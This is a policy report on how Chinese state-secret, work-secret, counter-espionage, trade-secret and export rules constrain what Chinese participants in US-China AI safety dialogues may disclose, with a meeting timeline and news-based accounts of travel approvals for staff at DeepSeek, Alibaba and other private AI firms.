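# Chinese secrecy laws and international dialogue on AI safety

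## What AI safety dialogues are and what they ask participants to reveal

International dialogues on artificial intelligence (AI) safety are meetings where people from different countries discuss how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm, through accidents or misuse, and what to do about it. Most attention goes to meetings between Chinese and American participants, because their countries build the most capable systems. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, adds that relations between the two countries are so strained that they are unlikely to share safety information by default.

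Chinese participants are bound by secrecy laws, which restrict what people in China may pass to foreigners. These laws mainly protect state secrets, which are matters of national security and interest that an authority has classified and that only certain people may know for a set time. Asking how many chips a laboratory has may seem like ordinary professional curiosity to a foreign scientist, but a Chinese scientist may be unable to answer lawfully, or may not know whether an answer would be lawful.

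### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats number talks by how official they are, and Track I means talks between governments. China and the United States held their first Track I talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then none for more than two years. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in September 2026 that a new official dialogue was in place. The presidents' summit in Washington a few days later ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*.

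Track 1.5 talks are unofficial, but some serving officials attend. The China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue began in 2023 and met for the third time in Beijing on 25 August 2026. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), a summary of a Chinese state television report, participants included representatives of Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks, and of the Asia Society on the American side.

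Track II dialogues exclude serving officials. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, define them as non-governmental, informal and unofficial contact between private citizens or groups. One example is a yearly dialogue on the digital economy, which held its eighth round in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The talks were off the record, but the delegations afterwards issued an agreed text with recommendations to both governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). Another example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series for leading scientists that has met five times since October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

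Unofficial talks are useful to governments partly because governments can disown them. R. David Edelman, a former US official who spent seven years in the Track II talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Sarah Beran, the top China official on the US National Security Council in 2022, said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that after Beijing cut off direct military talks that year, American officials used Track II meetings to float ideas for resuming them, then took the results back into formal channels.

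What participants say in these dialogues reaches people outside the room. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), an anonymous former US official described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer" and hoped that the Chinese side did the same. The official also assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, but did not mind because the Americans wanted to share it. A Chinese participant has to assume that someone on the American side has the same job, and some disclosures could be crimes under Chinese law.

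Few of these dialogues deal mainly with the most advanced AI. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight AI-focused Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022, and only two of them focused on frontier safety. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) noted that the number of Track II dialogues has been growing.

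### Who comes from China

The Chinese delegation of October 2025, for example, included the dean of Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits, the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, an executive of the semiconductor group NSIG, and Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Two of the four founders of IDAIS, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, hold posts at Tsinghua.

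State think tanks and retired officials also take part in the wider debate. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January 2026 for official AI talks to resume, and that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks a month later. Private companies send people too. A director at Alibaba's research institute was one of the experienced Track II participants on *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Retired military officers also join talks on military AI.

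A participant's legal position depends partly on their employer, which largely determines which secrets they hold. Retired officials and officers still know what they learned in office. Staff of state think tanks may handle "work secrets", which are unclassified information from state bodies that would cause harm if disclosed. An engineer at a private firm mostly holds the firm's own commercial information, unless the firm works for the state or the military. A university scholar could be in any of these positions, depending on who funds the research.

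Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections, on average, than American participants, and thought this might limit what the Chinese participants could say. They cited the precedent of the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons, where Soviet scientists were closer to their government than American scientists were to theirs.

People with the most sensitive technical knowledge have often been absent from these dialogues. Concordia AI found in 2024 that participants were mainly foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists and company representatives. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks while governments hold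 the power to act on it. Some participants may therefore stay silent on a question because they do not know the answer.

### Frontier AI, compute, evaluations and open weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it refers to change quickly. In spring 2024, Concordia AI's examples included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In September 2026, Lim and Kok named Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

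Compute is the computing power that developers use to train a model and later to run it for users. Training sets the model's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of data. People measure compute in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 60 days, or 1,440 hours, it uses 14.4 million chip-hours. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the run takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone can therefore estimate the total from three seemingly minor details, which are the number of chips, their type and the length of the run.

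A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. Testers might ask a model for help with a chemical weapon and record whether it refuses, or give it a piece of software and see whether it can break in.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers produced by training, and then run and test the model without asking the developer. The developer cannot take such a release back. This is one reason the scientists at the April 2026 IDAIS meeting in London wanted governments and developers to test the most capable models before release. Their statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

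The Chinese term *anquan* covers both safety (preventing accidents and misuse) and security (protecting systems from attack). The delegations of October 2025 noted that it does not exactly match American usage, so two people can agree to discuss "AI safety" but have different subjects in mind.

### What a foreign counterpart would want to know

Four kinds of information come up again and again: compute, model capabilities, military uses and evaluation results.

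On compute, outsiders would like to know how many advanced chips a Chinese developer has, who made them, and what share of them goes into one training run. This information helps predict how capable the next models will be, and it matters for any agreement to limit training. Guest and colleagues described a plan for governments to license the largest training runs and track clusters of chips, which nobody could carry out if the size of the clusters were hidden. But the US government could also use the information to judge how well its restrictions on chip exports are working. Beran told NPR that the fear of "chokepoints" is part of why the two countries find AI so hard to talk about.

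Questions about capabilities concern what the best models can do, including unreleased ones, such as whether they can find unknown flaws in widely used software or help a non-expert make a pathogen. The IDAIS scientists warned in April 2026 that groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, so early notice of a new ability gives other countries time to repair their systems. Guest and Williams give reasons not to tell a rival. A country that learns how strong the other's cyber defences are may invest in better attacks, target a weakness that has been revealed, or grow bolder because it is less unsure of what it faces.

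Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued for talks because they give Americans "visibility into where China is going". In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), she also speaks of understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Her candid argument for dialogue would give a Chinese security official an equally good reason to say little.

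Military uses are the most obviously sensitive of the four. A counterpart would want to know where the armed forces use AI, which decisions stay with a human, how often a system may fail and who investigates when it does. Xiao warns that one side could mistake a false warning or an unintended AI-enabled cyber action for a deliberate attack and have little time to discover the error.

Questions about how models are evaluated are generally less sensitive than questions about the results. Researchers publish methods for testing a model's hacking skill. But the results for a particular unreleased model also reveal its capabilities, and a record of failed safeguards shows an attacker where the model is vulnerable. Foreign experts still want the results because they show whether a developer has found a danger that other developers are about to face. The October 2025 delegations asked for less.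 They considered interoperable evaluation methods, meaning tests whose results each side can interpret, a realistic near-term goal. They also proposed that leading laboratories join a dialogue on "loss of control", the case in which an AI system acts outside human direction.

### Public facts, private judgements and non-public facts

Participants can discuss any of these subjects at three levels. Public facts are available for anyone to look up, such as a law, a technical paper or the behaviour of a downloadable model. Private judgements are a participant's own opinions, such as that a company's safeguards are weak or that a ministry will reject a proposal. Non-public facts are things the speaker knows through work or contacts but outsiders do not, such as the number of chips in a data centre.

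A private judgement can reveal a non-public fact. An engineer who says that Chinese-made chips will be good enough for the next model is giving an opinion, but a listener who knows where the engineer works also learns something about the chips. Guest and Williams saw the same problem in discussions of research priorities, where it may be hard to say what a company is investing in without giving some indication of what it can already do.

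The main reason to think trust requires more than public facts is that these facts rarely change what one side believes about the other, since both could read them before the meeting. The military AI dialogue that DefenseScoop described ran an exercise in which one invented country's weapon killed another's pilot because of an error in its algorithm. The participants concluded that nobody would believe the country's explanation that it was an error unless it had already done a great deal on safety standards and on openness about its technology. Guest and Williams noted that participants might deliberately disclose capabilities because they believe this builds trust, and that arms control seems easier where states can share information about the weapons.

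Private judgements let each side learn what the other fears and what it would accept. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, told NPR that people in Track II talks speak more candidly about sensitive issues because they do not have to reach a public consensus. To encourage such candour, Guest and colleagues recommend a "Chatham House" rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

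Some participants doubt that trust has to come first. Edelman described the Brookings-Tsinghua talks as based on mutual interest, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that the two countries would not need to establish strategic trust before setting up a system for reporting AI incidents. That is plausible, but secrecy would still be a problem, because an incident inside a laboratory is a non-public fact that someone must have permission to report.

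Much useful work needs only public facts. Participants can write a glossary or run scenarios set in invented countries. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, told DefenseScoop that the two sides had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. China-US Focus, a policy website, published the view that past expert exchanges were especially valuable for their simulations, along with their work on terminology and case studies. Guest and Williams list further topics whose discussion is unlikely to reveal capabilities or technical know-how, including published research on AI risks, "red lines" that no developer should cross, and lessons from regulating AI.

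Guest and Williams drew up their list to avoid spreading dangerous know-how or revealing capabilities against a government's wishes. Chinese law applies a different test, so lessons from regulation that are harmless by Guest and Williams's standard could be work secrets for a Chinese expert who advised a ministry on an unpublished draft rule.

### Timeline, 2019–2026

The entries include global meetings in which both Chinese and Western governments took part, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes that dialogue.

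| Date | Meeting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Brookings-Tsinghua Track II dialogue begins | Brookings |
| October 2023 | IDAIS-Oxford | Tsinghua University |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Concordia AI |
| March 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing | Concordia AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Official US-China AI dialogue, Geneva | Concordia AI |
| May 2024 | Track II dialogue on military AI, Thailand | DefenseScoop |
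| 2024 | IDAIS-Venice | Tsinghua University |
| 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai | Tsinghua University |
| 28–31 October 2025 | Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy, eighth round, Beijing | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations |
| 17–19 April 2026 | IDAIS-London | Tsinghua AIR |
| May 2026 | Trump-Xi summit, Beijing | Xiao |
| Summer 2026 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | Brookings |
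| 25 August 2026 | China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, third round, Beijing | MLex |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent-He Lifeng meeting, New York | Lim and Kok |
| Late September 2026 | Trump-Xi summit, Washington | Kelly and colleagues |

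## How Chinese law decides what may be told to foreigners

Participants in a dialogue have to consult several Chinese laws with different tests to work out what a scientist may tell a foreigner, because no single statute lists it. A fact may be a state secret or a work secret, and a fact that is neither can still count as "intelligence" under the criminal law. Commercial secrecy and export licensing laws may restrict the same fact for other reasons.

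### State secrets and scope lists

The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (the State Secrets Law) dates from 1988. Its current version, passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, took effect on 1 May 2024. Article 2 requires an authority to identify a state secret through a legal procedure, so sensitivity alone does not make a matter a state secret.

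Article 13 also limits state secrets to matters whose leak could harm the country's security or interests. It lists seven categories, including defence, economic and social development, and "secrets concerning science and technology". The seventh covers any other matter that the national secrecy bureau determines to be secret. The categories alone settle little because they are circular, defining a scientific secret as a secret matter in science. Officials rely on scope lists to tell which matters are secret.

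The secrecy bureau writes these lists, alone or with the ministry responsible for the field, while the Central Military Commission writes the military ones. The bureau's current classification rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定*, took effect on 1 May 2025. Under Article 7, each list has a general text and a catalogue that gives each item's name, secrecy level, duration of secrecy and permitted audience, as well as the rank of organisation that produces it. An invented entry might read "design parameters of system X, secret level, 20 years, project staff only". Authorities publish the lists only "within a relevant range", and Article 8 lets them classify a list itself. A scientist outside that range may be unable to check whether a list includes, for example, a model's score on a hacking test.

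Only certain bodies can classify information. Central and provincial authorities can use all three levels of secrecy, and prefecture-level cities can use the lower two. They can also delegate this power to an organisation that often produces secrets, defined as an average of at least six a year over the past three years. An ordinary AI company therefore cannot classify its own results. But if an organisation without this power produces a listed secret, it must protect it and report it to a higher authority at once.

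The 2025 rules also limit officials. Article 4 requires classification to be minimal and precise. Under Article 29, officials may not classify:

- matters that the public needs to know about or take part in
- work secrets, commercial secrets and private personal matters
- matters that are already lawfully public, or whose spread nobody can control
- matters that the law requires someone to publish

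A new subject can be secret before anyone has put it on a list. Article 25 of the law's implementing regulations, the State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), requires an organisation that finds an unlisted matter meeting the law's conditions to choose a provisional classification level, protect the matter and report it within ten working days. The secrecy authorities then have ten working days to decide. Under Article 18, a summary or reworking of a classified document takes on the document's classification, so a participant who has read a classified briefing cannot make it safe to share by paraphrasing it.

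### Scientific secrets

*科学技术保密规定* (2015) sets separate secrecy rules for science. The science ministry and the secrecy bureau issued it jointly that November to replace a 1995 version, and it does not appear to have been replaced since. Under Article 9, a scientific matter should be secret if its disclosure could weaken defence or public security, reduce China's international competitiveness in science and technology, constrain long-term development, or damage the country's reputation, rights or foreign relations.

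The competitiveness ground is very broad. It could cover a new method for training a frontier model at half the usual cost, even if the method had no military use. Under Article 11, however, officials may not classify science that is already public in China or abroad. Methods in published papers and the parameters of open-weight models are therefore safe to discuss.

The rules also tie classification to how the state manages science. Under Article 17, organisations should classify at specific points, such as when they plan a programme, approve a project or accept its results. Someone will often have considered whether a scholar's state-funded project should be classified, but this may not have happened for an engineer's work at a private company. Even so, Article 15 also requires individuals to protect a result that ought to be secret and to apply for classification.

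Article 41 leaves defence science to separate rules, so checking the 2015 rules alone is not enough to tell whether a fact about military AI is secret.

### Unmarked facts and combined data

Organisations must mark documents and equipment that contain state secrets. If they cannot, Article 21 of the State Council's regulations requires them to notify in writing the people entitled to know. A fact that comes up in conversation has no mark, so the speaker has to remember where it came from.

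The lack of a secrecy mark is not a full defence. Interpreting Article 111 of the Criminal Law, the Supreme People's Court (2001) told courts to convict people of supplying state secrets if they give foreigners unmarked information that they know, or should know, bears on national security and interests. "Should know" lets a court convict someone who did not realise that the information was sensitive, if the court thinks that a person in that position ought to have.

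Authorities may also decide whether information was a state secret or intelligence only after someone has disclosed it. Under Article 63 of the regulations, investigators and courts handling a suspected leak ask the secrecy bureau or its provincial counterpart for an appraisal. The appraisers have 30 days, which they can extend by another 30. They must follow the secrecy laws and scope lists, but the speaker may never have seen those lists.

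Data can also become sensitive when combined. Suppose one public notice gives the number of servers a data centre bought, another gives its electricity supply and a third names the customer. Someone who puts them together may learn how much compute a particular project has. Article 35 of the classification rules covers data that match a scope list once combined. It also covers unlisted combinations that are precise or large enough to meet the law's general test. Organisations must protect these unlisted combinations and refer them to the responsible central authority.

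This may conflict with the ban on classifying what is already public. The total is arguably public because anyone can add up the figures, but it is also arguably new information because nobody had published it, and the rules do not settle the question. The duty to protect combined data falls on state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets, so an independent scholar who uses only public notices has a better case than an official who uses a ministry's database.

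### Work secrets

Under Article 64 of the State Secrets Law, work secrets include information that these bodies produce or obtain from others, if leaking it would have "certain adverse effects". Besides unpublished draft rules, examples in AI policy might include a ministry's private opinion of a company, or test results that a developer gave to a regulator.

The final wording is looser than the draft. The October 2023 draft, included in NPC Observer's side-by-side comparison of the law's versions (*保守国家秘密法（修订）*), covered disclosures that would obstruct an organisation's normal work or harm national security or the public interest. The legislature replaced this with "certain adverse effects" and left the details to later rules.

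Under Article 73 of the regulations, central government bodies write the list of work secrets for their field and file it with the secrecy bureau. If a leak is serious, the people directly responsible face disciplinary action, which is much milder than a criminal sentence.

A state secret can remain restricted after it is declassified. Under Article 35 of the Henan provincial government's *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (2025), in force since February 2026, a declassified matter must become a work secret if it meets the test for one, and nobody may release it without the consent of the body that first classified it. A retired official from Henan therefore could not assume that an old secret is safe to discuss once its term has ended.

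### Intelligence and the Counter-Espionage Law

Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation or person. The usual sentence is five to ten years in prison, with less for minor cases and ten years to life for especially serious ones. Article 113 allows the death penalty if the offence does particularly grave harm to the state and the people. In 2001, the Supreme People's Court defined intelligence as matters that concern national security and interests and either are not yet public or should not be public under the relevant rules.

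Under this definition, information can be intelligence even if no authority has classified it. A work secret can therefore also be intelligence if it bears on national security, and telling it to a foreigner could then lead to prison instead of discipline. The same applies to a private company's non-public information. The definition's scope depends on the phrase "national security and interests", which in AI policy can cover chips, cyberattacks, biological weapons and economic competition.

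Article 4 of the Counter-Espionage Law, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国反间谍法* (2023), adds a wider category. Espionage can include unlawfully providing state secrets, intelligence, or "other documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests. This clause applies when someone in China acts at a foreigner's direction, with a foreigner's funding or in collusion with one, even if no spy agency is involved. Ordinary conversation at a conference does not obviously amount to collusion, though answering a foreign sponsor's detailed request for unpublished figures comes closer.

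The 2023 wording widened the definition of espionage but did not change Article 111, so a document that is merely "related to" national security is not automatically covered by that article. Participants who worry about the phrase may not know this.

These rules also apply to meetings held in Beijing. Article 3 of the State Council's *中华人民共和国反间谍法实施细则* (2017), written for an earlier version of the Counter-Espionage Law, defines foreign organisations to include their branches in China, and foreign individuals to include people living in China without Chinese nationality.

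### Approval and review before disclosure

Chinese organisations can lawfully give state secrets to foreigners, but Article 44 of the regulations requires them to assess the disclosure, sign a secrecy agreement with the recipient and make sure the recipient keeps to it. The 2015 science rules name the authority that approves disclosures of scientific secrets. The State Secrets Law is the source for the harm and duration listed in the table.

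| Level | Harm from a leak | Usual maximum term | Who can approve giving a scientific secret to foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | 30 years | In principle nobody; exceptionally, the national science authority, after the responsible central body agrees |
| Secret | Serious | 20 years | The responsible central body |
| Confidential | Ordinary | 10 years | The responsible central body or provincial department |

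This procedure suits a contract between institutions better than an open discussion. Article 30 of the science rules bars scientific secrets from public lectures, study visits and joint research. If a meeting will involve secrets, Article 45 of the regulations requires a classified programme, restricted attendance, approved premises and identity checks. A Track II dialogue at a hotel could hardly meet those conditions.

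People who hold scientific secrets have duties even when they don't intend to disclose any. Article 29 of the science rules requires them to report to their employer before taking part in a foreign exchange, and to complete a secrecy review before publishing a paper, applying for a patent or attending an academic event. An undated set of rules, *对外科技交流保密提醒制度*, adds a reminder system under which they sign a promise to keep secrets and fill in a registration form before a trip abroad, and report to their employer before an exchange inside China. They may also need approval to leave the country.

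Article 42 of the regulations also requires state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets to check each item for such secrets before release. A document that passes this review may still be restricted. The science ministry's standard for grading scientific reports, *科技报告保密等级代码与标识*, has a "restricted" level between open and classified. It covers reports with technical know-how or sensitive information whose circulation is limited for a time. A university scholar may therefore be unable to share a report even if it is unclassified.

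### Commercial secrets and technology exports

A company owns its commercial secrets. The market regulator's *商业秘密保护规定* (2026), in force since 1 June 2026, defines a commercial secret as information that the public does not know, that has commercial value and that its owner has taken suitable steps to protect. Article 5 lists data, algorithms and code, and under Article 7 data from failed experiments can also have commercial value.

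Employees can have a duty of secrecy even if they haven't signed an agreement, for instance because company rules require it. Fines for breaches range from 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or from 1 million to 5 million in serious cases, such as those that harm national interests. Breaches can also be crimes. Since 2021, Article 219-1 of the Criminal Law has prohibited unlawfully supplying commercial secrets to foreigners.

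Commercial secrets differ from state secrets mainly because their owner can consent to disclosure. If a company lets an engineer describe a model's training method to a foreign laboratory, the disclosure does not breach commercial secrecy. The company cannot authorize the disclosure of a state secret, and under Article 28 of the 2026 rules, the State Secrets Law governs commercial information that is also a state secret.

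China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) describes the new trade secret rules as an administrative modernisation rather than a major legal reform. Regulators were already urging AI companies to protect their trade secrets. The Shanghai market regulator's *人工智能行业企业商业秘密保护指南* (2024) is a guide for the city's AI firms that covers staff, technical safeguards and international cooperation.

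State-owned companies can have both state secrets and commercial secrets. The *Interim Regulations on the Protection of Commercial Secrets of Central State-Owned Enterprises* (2010), issued by SASAC, the body that supervises those companies, cite both the State Secrets Law and the law on unfair competition as their basis. An employee of such a company therefore has more to check before sharing information with foreigners than an employee of a start-up that does no state work.

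Export licensing covers transfers of technology. China keeps a list of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. Giving a foreign partner the code for a listed technology may count as a transfer even if the code is not secret, but telling them that a cluster has 20,000 chips does not. Participants are more likely to face this question in joint research than in discussion. A licence is not enough to export a classified result, because Article 35 of the science rules first requires the approvals in the table.

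### Four invented facts

Suppose a cluster has 20,000 advanced chips. If the company has lawfully published the number, anyone may repeat it, regardless of employer. If the cluster serves a classified project and the number is part of the secret, nobody, including a private contractor's staff, may reveal it without approval. For an official who learned the number because a ministry collected it from companies, it is probably a work secret.

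The law is unclear on whether an engineer at a private company that does no classified work may disclose the size of the company's chip inventory. Without the company's permission, disclosure would probably breach commercial secrecy. With permission it would not, and the number would probably not be a work secret either, because Article 64 covers only state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets. The number could still count as intelligence. A prosecutor could argue that it helps the United States judge its chip restrictions, and the engineer could reply that one company's inventory is ordinary business information.

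**An unreleased model solves 60 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test.** The developer may discuss the published test and how it works. A state laboratory that ran the test for a classified project may not reveal the score. If it ran the test for a regulator as unclassified work, the score is probably a work secret, and the laboratory would have to review it before release.

If a private developer consents to disclosure, the legal status of the score is harder to judge than that of the chip count. A model that scores 60 per cent might be seen as a useful tool for finding software faults or as a new means of attack, and the second view brings the score closer to national security. If the developer released the model with open weights, foreigners could run the test themselves, and officials could hardly classify the general score. Details of weaknesses the model found in particular Chinese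 systems could remain secret.

If a company has a contract to adapt a model for a military unit, participants may repeat a public announcement of the contract but may not describe its classified contents, even after leaving the company. Under Article 41 of the State Secrets Law, companies that research or produce weapons must pass a secrecy review and obtain a qualification, so their staff can hardly claim ignorance. University laboratories that do military work have a similar certification.

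The legal status of an unannounced contract for something ordinary, such as software that sorts a barracks' maintenance requests, is less certain. The contract may not be on any military scope list. But the Central Military Commission writes those lists, the contract is not public, and a court would probably expect an employee to see that a military customer is sensitive. The uncertainty is much the same for private companies, state-owned companies and universities.

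A model's safeguards might fail, for example, and let it give a tester usable help with a dangerous pathogen. The developer's staff may discuss the failure with foreigners if the developer has published it, but not if a classified biosecurity project ran the test. If a state evaluation body recorded the failure for a ministry, it is likely to be a work secret, and telling a foreigner could be a crime if the information also counts as intelligence.

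Suppose instead that a private company found the failure and told nobody. The test data would probably be a commercial secret. Article 15 of the 2026 rules lets an employee report such information to Chinese state bodies, in accordance with the law, to protect national security or the public interest. The exception does not mention foreign scientists, so the employee would need the company's consent to warn a foreign laboratory.

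Even with that consent, the company's legal position is unsettled. The company could argue that the public needs to know about such dangers, which is one of the grounds that bar officials from classifying a matter. But that ground limits only classification, and information can count as intelligence without being classified. Reporting the failure to a ministry first may complicate matters, because the ministry could make its record a work secret while the company still holds its own copy. It is unclear in law whether the ministry's decision would then bind the company.

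### How far the law reaches

One view is that the rules mostly bind officials and people who hold secrets. Geotechnopolit, in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, argues that foreign commentators exaggerated the 2024 revision. Work secrets were not new, since the Civil Servant Law of 2005 already required civil servants to keep them. The article also reproduces answers from the head of the secrecy bureau, who presented the revision as a way to classify more accurately and declassify on time. *Classified information in China* cites comments to Reuters by the legal scholar Ryan Mitchell, who also read the change narrowly and thought it was probably meant to cover how state institutions are organised and make decisions.

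The texts support this view well. Most of the detailed duties, including those to review publications, protect work secrets and manage combined data, fall on "authorities or institutions", which Article 7 of the State Secrets Law defines as state bodies and organisations involving state secrets. The 2025 rules also make over-classification an error for which officials can face criticism or discipline. NPC Observer's comparison shows that the definition of a state secret in Article 2 is identical in the 2010 and 2024 texts. *Classified information in China* cites a New York Times description of the definition as "so broad" that it could include anything the authorities choose, but if that is right, it was already that broad in 2010.

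The other view is that vague rules lead prudent people to say less than the law allows. Article 5 imposes a duty of secrecy on every company and citizen, some scope lists are secret, and the definition of intelligence covers more than classified matters. Geotechnopolit concedes that work secrets created "a more ambiguous area" and that investigations of foreign consulting companies had added to people's concern. It also notes that the 2023 Counter-Espionage Law already obliges ordinary citizens and businesses to keep work secrets about counter-espionage confidential.

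Employers have their own reasons to be strict. Article 4 of the Ministry of State Security's *反间谍安全防范工作规定* (2021) makes every organisation, including companies, responsible for teaching its staff about national security and mobilising them to prevent espionage. A manager who has to apply this to hundreds of engineers may find it easier to forbid discussion of unpublished results than to judge each one. The rules on leak cases, *泄密案件查处办法*, in force since 2018, encourage the same caution among people who hold secrets. Their Article 4 treats a state secret as leaked once it has gone beyond its permitted scope of access, unless someone can show that no unauthorised person learned it.

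The evidence for the first view is stronger on who has formal duties, but people without those duties can still be at risk because Article 111 applies to anyone. The evidence for the second view shows why a person might stay silent, but none of these texts measures how often that happens or separates fear of the law from loyalty to an employer. Court decisions would help show where the limits are, but Chinese courts hear state secrets cases in closed session, so participants have few examples to learn from.

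The penalties make silence the safer choice in doubtful cases. Wrongly disclosing a secret can put a scientist in prison for years, while an official who wrongly classifies a fact risks criticism or discipline. So a scientist who cannot consult the relevant scope list may reasonably refuse to discuss a fact that no authority has classified.

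## Travel approvals for researchers at DeepSeek, Alibaba and other private firms

An engineer at a private company that does no state work has fewer formal secrecy duties than officials or state laboratory staff, but may still be unable to attend a meeting abroad. In early 2025, Chinese authorities were reportedly advising leading AI executives and researchers not to visit the United States, and by May 2026 some needed official approval for foreign trips. Public knowledge of these controls comes mostly from four reports by three American news organisations, all based on anonymous sources.

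### From advice to approval

The Wall Street Journal first reported the travel warnings at the end of February 2025. According to Reuters' summary, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials were discouraging executives in AI and other strategic industries from visiting the United States or its allies unless absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and, once home, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* adds that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province and that there was no official ban.

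A stricter measure followed at DeepSeek, whose parent company is in Zhejiang and whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. Citing three people familiar with the company, Osawa and Liu reported in The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* that company executives had "in recent weeks" forbidden some research and development staff to travel abroad freely. According to NDTV, The Information also reported that the parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding key employees' passports so that they could not leave without approval.

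Other outlets that retold this story disagreed about who gave the order. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first attributes the confiscation to the Chinese government and then to High-Flyer. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* says the authorities compelled High-Flyer to keep the passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* leaves the question open. The Decoder's account fits the original best, because Osawa and Liu attributed the travel limits to company executives and only the screening of potential investors to the provincial government.

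DeepSeek's own restrictions were in place by March 2025, although the reports also seem to disagree on when they began. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published in May 2026, dates them to "earlier this year". But it also places them in March, shortly after R1 appeared and around the time of the Wall Street Journal's report. Both of those events happened in 2025, so the year is almost certainly a mistake. Nobody has established how many of the roughly 130 people DeepSeek then employed were covered, or whether the restrictions continued without a break into 2026.

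Bloomberg reported a wider measure on 26 May 2026. According to its story, reprinted in ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), government agencies told startup founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval before going abroad. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their trips, but did not necessarily have to wait for permission. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Bloomberg. Ghosh (2026) noted in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

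In September, Bloomberg reported that the controls now covered some families. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary, says that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips. It was unclear whether this applied to the families of everyone on the list, which officials planned to expand. A Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), adds that two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' travel.

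Three newsrooms with separate sources have described controls that tightened over 19 months, which makes the general trend credible. The details are less certain because no government document setting out the approvals is public, and the many articles that repeat the story add little independent evidence.

### Who chooses, and on what ground

Bloomberg's sources said that agencies add people based on their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. Two engineers on the same team could therefore have different travel rights, and a foreign organiser could not tell from their job titles which one to invite. The sources did not name the agencies that choose people or those that approve trips. SecurityLab's *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома* (2026) notes that the authorities have not published the posts, companies or criteria that bring a family under the rule. The public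 also does not know how long applications take, how often officials refuse them, or whether applicants can appeal.

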